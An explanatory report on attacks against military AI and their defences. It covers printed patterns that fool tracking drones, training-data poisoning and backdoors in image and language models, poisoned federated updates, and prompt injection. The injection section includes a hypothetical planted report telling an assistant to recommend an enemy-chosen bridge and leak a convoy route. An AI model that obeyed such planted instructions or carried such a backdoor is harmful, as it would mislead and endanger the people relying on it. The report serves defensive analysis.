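The strongest evidence that a printed pattern can control a flying drone comes from Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, a paper accepted for the NDSS security conference in 2026. They attacked drones that follow a person automatically. The user selects the person in one image, and the tracking software draws a box around the same person in each later image. Many such drones judge distance from the size of the box. An object of size s at distance d has the size

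p = f · s / d

in the image, where f is the focal length of the lens. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone moves forward until the box returns to its original size.

In the attack, the person holds an open umbrella towards the drone. The printed pattern makes the software draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. If the box shrinks to half its original width, the drone has to halve its distance, say from 12 metres to 6, to restore that width. Some patterns were designed to keep shrinking the box as the drone approached.

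When the attacker had full knowledge of the tracking model, these progressive patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, against both models tested. For safety, however, an experimenter carried the drone forward until the box returned to its original size, instead of flying it. The paper also reports 100% success at getting the drone within 9 metres, but some trials started closer than that.

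Xie and colleagues then flew three consumer drones ten times each, without knowing their tracking models. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never hit the umbrella. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 started about 2 metres away. The Neo crashed into the umbrella in six flights and the X1 in eight. With only ten flights per drone, six successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

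Only one of the printed patterns worked on the consumer drones. It resembled a standing person and was not one of the progressive designs, so the more sophisticated parts of FlyTrap remain untested on commercial products.

The experiment shows that a printed umbrella can deceive a closed commercial system in flight, which matters for any military drone that steers by a tracking box. It doesn't show that soldiers could defend themselves this way. Pulling a strike drone closer would help it reach its target, so the attack makes more sense against a reconnaissance drone that follows from a fixed distance. Consumer drones usually track people from within 20 metres, but a military drone may watch from much farther away, perhaps with a thermal camera. The person holding the umbrella would also first have to notice the drone.

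### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training includes attacks in the training process. For each training image, the developers search for the change that causes the largest error, and then adjust the model to reduce that error:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

If the search takes ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing.

Adversarial training can also make the model less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a fine surface texture identifies trucks correctly 95% of the time and their outline 90% of the time. An attacker can reverse what the texture indicates but can't change the outline. A model that relies on texture is right 95% of the time on ordinary images but only 5% of the time under attack. Adversarial training would teach it to rely on the outline, making it right 90% of the time in both cases. The army would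 lose five percentage points of accuracy on missions without an attack in exchange for protection on missions with one.

The loss depends on what the developers add to the training set. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add camouflage to some of their training pictures. This raised the detector's mAP on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 and didn't reduce it on plain ones. Even crude black bars across the pictures raised mAP on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6. Real camouflage varies less than the worst change an attacker could calculate, so the model may lose fewer useful cues.

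Adversarial training protects best against the kinds of change that developers included in the training. A model trained against faint changes across a whole image may still fail when a bright patch covers a tenth of it. *PBCAT* (2025) extends the method to patches. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for trackers like those they attacked.

### Randomised smoothing and its limits

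Adversarial training comes without a guarantee, because a better attack may always turn up. Randomised smoothing provides one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the model gives that answer with probability p, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99:

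R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee that changes to an image smaller than a given radius will not change the model's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in every colour value. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model was correct, with a guarantee up to a radius of 0.5, on 49% of the images.

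The software can only estimate p, which takes many runs. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, it would need 688 noisy copies that all gave the same answer, since 0.99⁶⁸⁸ ≈ 0.001. For video at 30 images a second, that is more than 20,000 runs a second. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* calls this slowness the method's main weakness. Stronger noise could increase the radius, but it also makes the object harder to recognise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found such a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

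A radius of 1.16 is also tiny. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224 by 224 image, each colour value can change by only 0.003, less than one brightness level. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels can change the image by √7,500 ≈ 87. The model may still recognise the object after such changes, but smoothing no longer guarantees it.

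Patch certificates assume a limit on the area that an attacker can change instead of on the total size of the change. In a method that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, which Xie and colleagues list among the certified defences, the model classifies narrow parts of the image separately, and the most common answer wins. Suppose it classifies 224 overlapping vertical bands, each 19 pixels wide. A patch 42 pixels wide can touch at most 42 + 19 − 1 = 60 of them. If 180 bands give the answer "truck" and 30 give the runner-up, "car", the worst possible patch could switch 60 votes from "truck" to "car". "Truck" would still win by 120 to 90, whatever colours the attacker chose.

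Developers of certified defences against adversarial patches have to assume a maximum patch size in advance, and a net over the whole vehicle would exceed any useful limit. If the defence classifies narrow bands of the image, each band may also show too little of a distant truck to identify it. Most certificates cover the label of a whole image. Xie and colleagues knew of none for trackers, which also have to place the bounding box correctly.

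### Checking other sensors and earlier images

A printed pattern that changes a vehicle's appearance usually does little to its engine heat or radar reflection. A drone with a thermal camera or radar can therefore check whether those sensors disagree with its ordinary camera. The simplest test is a presence check, which raises an alarm when radar detects an object and the ordinary camera doesn't. This works against a patch that hides a boat, but not against a disguise that makes the camera label the boat harmless, because both sensors still detect a boat.

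Reifschneider proposes checking whether a boat moves like the type the camera reports. A recreational boat, for example, rarely heads straight for a port installation at 20 knots. He took recorded tracks of harmless vessels and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. Among boats labelled recreational that made a direct run at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, checking how fast they were closing in caught 94–95%, compared with 12% when checking speed alone.

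The attacker can stay below both limits, but he would need at least 31 minutes to arrive from 6 nautical miles away. He can also pass by harmlessly and turn late, which may leave about a minute's warning. The two checks together raised false alarms on 12.3% of recreational traffic, so a port with 200 such boats a day would get about 25 false alarms. Reifschneider had no radar recordings and used position reports broadcast by the vessels, so the results might differ with real radar.

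Combining sensors doesn't guarantee that one will correct another's error. Reifschneider cites studies in which an attack on one sensor caused the combined system to fail even though the others were correct. An attacker can also target several sensors at once. Xie and colleagues cite work from 2021 on objects that both the camera and the laser scanner of a self-driving car fail to detect. On a battlefield, a decoy with a heater and metal reflectors could look real to a camera, a thermal sensor and radar. A vehicle hiding from all three needs a covering that works in each band, which costs more and is harder to get right than a printed sheet.

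A drone can also compare successive images. A patch that works from one angle may fail a second later as the drone moves, so the software can keep a record of a truck that disappears for a few frames. If frames were independent, a patch that hid the truck in 29% of them would hide it in five consecutive frames only 0.2% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the same patch stays on the same roof in much the same light.

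### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a check can design the pattern to evade it. Xie and colleagues tried this against PercepGuard, software that tests whether a tracking box changes shape and moves as a person's would. On recorded video, PercepGuard raised an alarm on 60.7% of the original attacks but only 2.8% of the adapted ones. For a second check, VOGUES, which also examines the person's pose, the rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. VOGUES caught more of the adapted attacks than PercepGuard, but it also raised an alarm for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas.

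*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences that look for patches, using 94,000 images and 13 kinds of attack. Attacks adapted to the defences could substantially bypass them, though defences that used complex or randomised models held up relatively well. Testing a defence only on old patches therefore doesn't show that it will stop new ones designed to defeat it. An enemy who captures a drone can study both its model and its defences, so designers should assume that the enemy knows both.

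DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to improve this kind of testing with its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). DARPA (2019) said existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. In 2021 the programme released Armory, a testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks and change the scenario (DARPA, 2021). The programme also used a public set of real-world examples of patch attacks (ExecutiveGov, 2021). GARD's manager told MeriTalk that cryptography had improved because outsiders were allowed to try to break it, and that he wanted the same for machine learning.

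DARPA had handed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The problem remained open. Zheng and colleagues published their results in 2025, and *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes a shortage of patch datasets as a significant limit on developing defences. DARPA has since turned to field tests of military AI in its SABER programme, which a later section covers.

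## How does poisoned training data change a model, and how can it be stopped?

Poisoned training data affects every copy of a model, because training fits the model to the false examples along with the true ones. An adversarial patch, by contrast, works only while the camera can see it.

### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

The simplest attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. If someone relabels a random 10% of the truck pictures as cars, the model minimizes the usual measure of error by giving "truck" a score of about 0.9 instead of 1 when it sees a truck. "Truck" still gets the highest score, so random false labels have to be numerous before they change many answers. Carefully chosen samples may do more harm. ExecutiveGov cites a TechRepublic figure that poisoning 3% of a training set cut accuracy by 11%. Developers would probably notice a drop of that size in an ordinary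 test.

An attacker who concentrates on one class needs far fewer false labels. For example, 300 pictures in a set of 100,000 might show a particular air-defence vehicle. If he relabels 200 of those as "civilian lorry", the model fits the training labels best by classifying the vehicle as a lorry. He has changed 0.2% of the labels, and overall accuracy falls by at most 0.3 percentage points. The developers will see the problem only if they check each class separately, using test pictures whose labels he couldn't change.

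A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Here the attacker might add pictures of tanks with an orange stripe, labelled "lorry". A very simple model shows why training picks this up:

score for "lorry" = w·x + v·t

where x stands for the ordinary features of the picture, and t is 1 if the stripe is there and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts the weights w and v. After each picture, it changes v by

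η · (y − p) · t

where η is the step size, y is 1 if the label is "lorry" and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gave to "lorry". In every honest picture t is 0, so v doesn't move. Only the poisoned pictures move it, and they all push it up. A million extra honest pictures would not push it back down. When the stripe is absent, v·t is zero and the model behaves normally, so tests on ordinary pictures reveal nothing.

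In a real network, the weights that respond to orange stripes also serve other purposes, so training on clean data can disturb a backdoor as a side effect.

### Where an enemy can reach the data

| Source | Who could alter it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who can post on a website | A language model learns a false claim or a trigger |
| Commercial imagery | The supplier, or an intruder in its archive | Altered or missing pictures |
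| Contractors' labels | A bribed or planted labeller | One type of vehicle gets the wrong label |
| Pretrained models | Whoever trained or hosts the model | The backdoor arrives with the download |
| Footage from the front | The enemy, by choosing what the cameras see | The model learns a misleading shortcut |

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that no single organisation can realistically vet all the public datasets and ready-made models it uses. Footage from the front is a particular problem because the enemy can poison it without breaking into any system. For example, adversaries might change the appearance of their vehicles in the images used for training, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute cited by ExecutiveGov.

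Suppose an army paints a white stripe on all its supply lorries for six months and on none of its tanks. A model trained on footage from that period may learn that a stripe means "lorry", and the army could then paint stripes on its tanks so that the model mistakes them for lorries. A model can therefore learn a false rule even when every picture in its training data is genuine and every label is correct.

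Models also learn such shortcuts without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and give the example of a model whose training images always show cows on grass, so it relies on the grass to recognize cows. An enemy who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the poisoning of a fielded military model. This is only mildly reassuring, because DARPA officials say that there is currently no way to assess deployed military AI for such weaknesses and that the risks "remain unknown" (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). A backdoor would also leave no trace in a mission log if its trigger had never appeared.

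### The 250-document study

The best-known poisoning experiment concerns language models. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text to poison a model, which would be impractical for a large one.

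*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger (the word "sudo", according to ExecutiveGov) and then gibberish. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce nonsense after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

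The researchers measured the nonsense by its perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the effect was about the same. This roughly matches the equation for v, because clean text without the trigger does little to counteract the poison.

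The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

Retellings of the study often omit its limits. ExecutiveGov writes that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size", but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also one of the simplest behaviours to teach a model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that a commercial model receives. They did find that continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

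The documents also have to get into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for text posted in the comments under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Of the comments they inserted into stored copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages:

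0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. A program could feasibly do this, though it would be a lot of work for a person. The estimate comes from one openly published set of filters. The researchers also posted nothing on real websites, whose defences against automated posting might stop many attempts.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

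*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish survived later training when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful action would also survive, in this case downloading a program from the attacker's server and running it. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, and then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands into a computer.

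One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table shows the percentage of test requests on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
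|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack counts as successful if any of 32 attempts works, which makes it look stronger than it would be on a single try. An agent that obeyed the trigger 7% of the time would score about 90%, since 1 − 0.93³² ≈ 0.90. But an agent in daily use has many chances to obey the trigger, and one success may be enough for the attacker. The poisoned agents almost never issued the command on harmless requests, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability.

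The largest model still issued the command on 1.4% of requests containing the rare string when only 2,500 documents, 0.0005% of the training text, were poisoned. That figure comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model, at 4 billion parameters, is small by current standards, and nobody has tested the attack at full scale.

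Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. Their poison contained no trigger and favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pretraining on data containing 0.1% poison, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Training it to follow instructions reduced the difference to 2.6 points, about 14% of the original effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after the same training.

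The two results may be compatible. A general preference affects ordinary answers, so ordinary training may change it, but that training has little to correct when the behavior depends on a trigger that never appears in the clean data. The two teams also measured success differently.

Training on clean data can remove a triggered backdoor if it targets the behaviour that the trigger sets off. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, then switched the backdoor off by training the models to prefer the harmless answer in each pair they were shown. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a reasoning model still succeeded more than 50% of the time after similar training on 10,000 mathematical examples, which also made the model worse at its ordinary work. Further training is therefore worth doing,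 but an army can't rely on it to clean a model whose origin it doubts.

### Has the Pravda network poisoned chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites, unrelated to the newspaper. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 sites, which mostly republish state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that its intended audience was AI models. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The tactic matters to armed forces because the Pentagon now offers its staff commercial language models through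 its GenAI.mil platform.

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that 33% of the answers repeated the falsehoods (The Decoder). *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, using obscure ones and counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. In the paper's own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers, of which 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Of the 416, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support the falsehood.

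Nearly all the citations came in response to questions about very specific claims that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because their web searches found little else, a situation known as a data void. Later studies mostly fit this explanation:

- The German broadcaster NDR found the network cited in response to only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.
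- A NATO-accredited research centre found 4,531 citations of sources tied to hostile states in answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. Only 44 were from the Pravda network, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The Russian foreign ministry and established outlets such as Sputnik appeared far more often.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers, but the questions deliberately covered topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

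These tests mainly concern what a chatbot finds when it searches the web, which the next section covers. A developer can block a website from search results in minutes, but it is much harder to remove the effect of text the model has already been trained on.

The most direct evidence on training data is an audit in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny part of an archive that collects about 2 billion pages in each crawl. The group couldn't test whether a model had learned from the pages, because the training text for the large open model it used ended in December 2023, before most of them existed.

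The same model completed a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but it reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. So a text's presence in the archive doesn't show that a model learned it. DFRLab also writes that the only way to fix a poisoned model is to retrain it fully. That is a stronger claim than the 250-document study it cites supports, because continued training on clean data weakened a backdoor in that study. Developers can also keep known propaganda sites out of the training data from the start. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a European language model, excluded the Pravda network's domains.

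### Signatures, hashes and access control

In 2025 CISA, the NSA and partner agencies issued guidance on securing AI data. According to ExecutiveGov, its advice includes verifying the source of data when collecting it and checking its quality. The person or device that supplies a picture can sign it. The developers compute a hash of each picture together with its label, and sign the full list of hashes. For 100,000 pictures, 32-byte hashes take up 3.2 MB. Before each training run, a program computes the hashes again and rejects any file that doesn't match.

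This catches an intruder who changes the files after the developers have recorded them. But signed data can still be false, as with the drone that reported a false position, because a signature proves only where the data came from. A camera can sign a genuine picture of a decoy, and a bribed labeller can sign a false label. If investigators later find that a contractor lied, they can still use the signatures to identify everything he signed and retrain the model without it.

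Access control limits how much any one person can change. Suppose 20 people label the pictures, and a program sends each picture to two of them at random. A single dishonest labeller will be contradicted by an honest one unless the honest one makes the same mistake. If two labellers conspire, the chance that both receive a given picture is

(2/20) × (1/19) ≈ 0.5%

The colluding labellers would jointly control one or two of the 300 pictures of the air-defence vehicle, far short of the 200 they need. If they could choose which pictures to label, they could control all 300. Having two people label each picture doubles the work, and the check fails if camouflage deceives them both.

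Web text has millions of authors and is almost never digitally signed. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing archived copies of a page to see what visitors have added.

### Finding poisoned data and hidden triggers

Before training, developers can look for samples that differ from the rest. A program converts each picture into a list of numbers describing its features, finds the centre of each class and flags pictures far from the centre of their class. This will probably catch a tank labelled "lorry", but it won't catch a correctly labelled lorry with a stripe on it.

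A filter that removes 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiment. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500, and the filter would then have to remove at least 96% of them to leave no more than 100. Developers can use a strict filter, because wrongly discarding 1% of a million clean documents does little harm compared with letting the poison through. However, the poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical writing, which is hard for a filter to detect.

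An army that buys a finished model may never see its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in such models. The programme began work in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Its research teams developed two main methods.

Weight analysis is a way to find backdoors by checking a model's weights for unusual statistics, without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when similar clean ones are available for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

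Trigger inversion searches for the pattern that would set off a backdoor. For each class, the program looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class:

minimise over m and δ: (1/N) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ with δ pasted over area m), target class) + λ · size(m)

Here L is the error when the model doesn't answer with the target class, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Suppose a model knows 15 types of vehicle. If 14 of them need a patch covering 10% of the picture and "lorry" needs one covering only 0.5%, somebody may have planted a trigger for "lorry". The small patch may also be a natural trojan, because the search finds accidental triggers as well as planted ones.

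Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, though it takes a lot of computing. Methods that worked on images often failed on text and needed substantial changes. They describe the problem as unsolved for large language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers, and testing a million a second would take about four years. Search methods can avoid testing every combination, but a trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, with no fixed words to find.

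Removing a backdoor is even harder. Further training and similar repairs reduced the threat in TrojAI's tests, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was free of backdoors. If an army finds a backdoor and still has trustworthy data, training a new model is safer than repairing the old one.

### Voting among separately trained models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) also proposed a voting defence with a guarantee against poisoned data, and it works without identifying the poisoned samples. Developers divide the training data into separate shares, train one model on each and let the models vote. A hash of each sample determines its share, so adding one sample affects only one model.

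Suppose there are 240 models. For a certain picture, 180 vote "truck" and 60 vote "car". In the worst case, each poisoned sample lands in a different share and switches one vote from "truck" to "car". That reduces the lead of 120 by two, so the vote can withstand about

(180 − 60) / 2 = 60

poisoned samples. With 59, "truck" still wins by 121 to 119. With 60, the vote is tied, and the result depends on a fixed rule for ties. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the rule as choosing whichever class comes first in the list.

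The 60 samples are those the attacker adds or deletes. Altering an existing sample counts as a deletion plus an addition, because the new version may have a different hash and so join a different share. The guarantee therefore covers only 30 altered samples. It also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), if the trigger wouldn't deceive a model trained on clean data. An adversarial patch can deceive such a model, so it needs a separate defence.

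The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each of the 240 models learns from only 1,000 of the 240,000 pictures. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the answers against more than 500 added samples on MNIST, a set of simple handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each sample in several models. A drone would also have to run all 240 models on every image, which means 7,200 runs a second for video at 30 images a second.

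Military developers would usually start from a pretrained model because they have little data of their own. If all 240 voting models start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in it could spread to all of them, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Video causes another difficulty, because a single clip of a disguised vehicle may contain 200 nearly identical images. Spread at random over 240 shares, they would reach about 136 models, more than enough to change the result. Developers can avoid this by assigning whole clips, or everything from one contractor, to the same share. If they group by contractor, the vote above would withstand 60 dishonest contractors, however many pictures each one supplied, as long as none of them could pose as several. Signed records of who supplied each picture would help to prevent contractors from doing so.

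### Learning in the field

A model trained on summer fields may do badly in a winter city, so armies want drones that can keep learning during operations. Sending all their video to a central computer would overload the radio links and give the enemy more to intercept. In federated learning, each unit trains its own copy of the model on the data it has collected and sends a server only the resulting changes in the model's parameters. The server averages these changes and sends back the updated model.

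Scaleout, a Swedish company, has tested its system with NATO's backing. RBC-Ukraine, citing Ars Technica, reports that in a January 2026 trial in Sweden, a cheap strike drone found several targets, chose an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it without a direct command from an operator. In June, at an air base in Uppsala, field units kept training their models after losing contact with the central laboratory and combined the results when the connection returned. The report gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention any test with false updates.

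In *Britain is racing to build killer drones*, the company's chief executive, Hellander, argues that keeping data on the devices makes these systems much easier to secure because hackers have no central store to raid. This is a vendor's claim, but a reasonable one about secrecy. Federated learning does less to protect integrity, because the server never sees the pictures behind an update and can't check them.

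Suppose ten drones each report how much to change one of the model's numbers. Nine honest ones report +0.1. The enemy has captured the tenth, which reports −10. The average is

(9 × 0.1 − 10) / 10 = −0.91

so one drone has reversed the decision of the other nine. The server can set a limit on the size of each change. With a limit of 0.2, the average becomes (0.9 − 0.2)/10 = +0.07, and the captured drone can only slow the learning down.

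Another remedy is the trimmed mean. For each number in the model, the server sorts the reports, discards a few of the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Discarding one at each end removes the −10 and gives +0.1. Taking the median, the middle value, has a similar effect. These rules work only while honest units sufficiently outnumber captured ones. Even then, a captured drone can slowly push the model in one direction by always reporting a value near the edge of the honest range. The server also needs access to the individual reports, so these rules cannot be used with encryption that reveals only their sum.

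Trimming also removes honest reports that differ from the majority. Suppose all ten drones are honest, but eight fly over farmland and report +0.1, while two fly over a city and report +1.0. A plain average gives +0.28. A trimmed mean that discards two reports at each end gives +0.1, and so does the median. The model learns nothing from the city, although city pictures may be what it lacks. The server can't distinguish two drones over unfamiliar ground from two captured ones by the numbers alone.

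The server could average the city drones' updates separately. But that group has only two members, and if one reports +1.0 and the other −1.0, the server has no majority to follow. Somebody would have to look at the pictures, which means sending at least a few over the radio. The server can also test each new model on a trusted set of pictures and return to the previous version if accuracy drops. This would catch an update that damages the model in general, but a backdoor would pass unless the test pictures contained its trigger.

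## How can false text mislead agents built on language models?

An enemy who can't alter training data may still be able to mislead a language model through the text it processes while in use. The small vision models on most military drones aren't vulnerable to this, because they turn pictures into labels and don't follow written orders. Armed forces mostly use language models on staff computers and military networks.

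### Where armed forces use language models

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would deploy their most advanced AI on its classified networks. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the stated aims include helping troops make decisions. The department reported that more than 1.3 million personnel had already used the unclassified tools on its GenAI.mil platform (TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*).

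Planners and commanders also use decision-support systems, which combine many sources of information and suggest what to do. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military used one of them, the Maven Smart System, for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. These systems may contain several kinds of AI, so a recommendation doesn't necessarily come from a language model. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests for AI in command, intelligence and targeting, but these also cover AI in general, not just language models.

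The US Army is training agents to defend its networks. Such agents are usually built on language models. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to develop agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer. The agents trained in a sandbox, an isolated test system, before starting work on the Army's part of the military network. In October the command's head, Lieutenant General Eubank, said none had "strayed" so far, The Vanguard USA reports. Human operators check the agents' work, and the command plans to loosen the restrictions gradually. The Army hasn't yet decided which responses to an attack the agents may carry out themselves.

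All these systems read text that an enemy can influence. An intruder on a network chooses file names and sends web requests that end up in the logs a cyber agent reads. Israel spent years using AI to sort through intercepted intelligence before its war against Iran, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. People who suspect their messages are being intercepted can write them to mislead.

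### Why a model can mistake data for an order

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text or other data that a language model reads and then follows. It works because the agent's software joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, describes the agent's choice of action as

aₜ ~ P(aₜ | Hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁; θ)

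where aₜ is the next action, H the history so far, o the latest observation (such as a web page) and θ the model's parameters. The commander's order is in H and the enemy's web page is in o, but the model uses both to compute the same probability.

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program sends the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language-model developers mark each part of the input and train the model to give priority to the developers' rules. This helps, but it is a learned tendency and may fail when the wording is unfamiliar.

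Mostafavi argues that any untrusted text an agent retrieves amounts to executable code. That seems too strong, since a model often ignores an injected instruction, whereas a processor runs whatever code it receives. But an agent reads a lot of text. If each planted document has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that reads 300 of them will obey at least one with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

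*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

### From a planted report to a wrong recommendation

Suppose a staff officer asks a planning assistant which of two bridges a supply convoy should use. The assistant searches an archive of 200,000 reports, including local news and social media posts. The search software turns the question q and each report d into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks the reports by

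similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The enemy has posted a false report about the northern bridge online, and the army's software has copied it into the archive. The assistant's search software gives the language model the five reports that most closely match the question. The false report is one of them, so it makes up a fifth of what the model reads, though only 0.0005% of the archive. This attack is called poisoned retrieval. Unlike poisoned training text, it doesn't change the model, so deleting the report removes the problem unless the assistant has already saved the claim in its notes.

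The planted report might contain an instruction, placed where a human reader wouldn't notice it, for AI systems to recommend the southern bridge and ignore other reports. If the model follows it, the officer gets a confident recommendation to send the convoy over the bridge the enemy has chosen. If the assistant can also send messages, the instruction could be to pass on the convoy's route as well.

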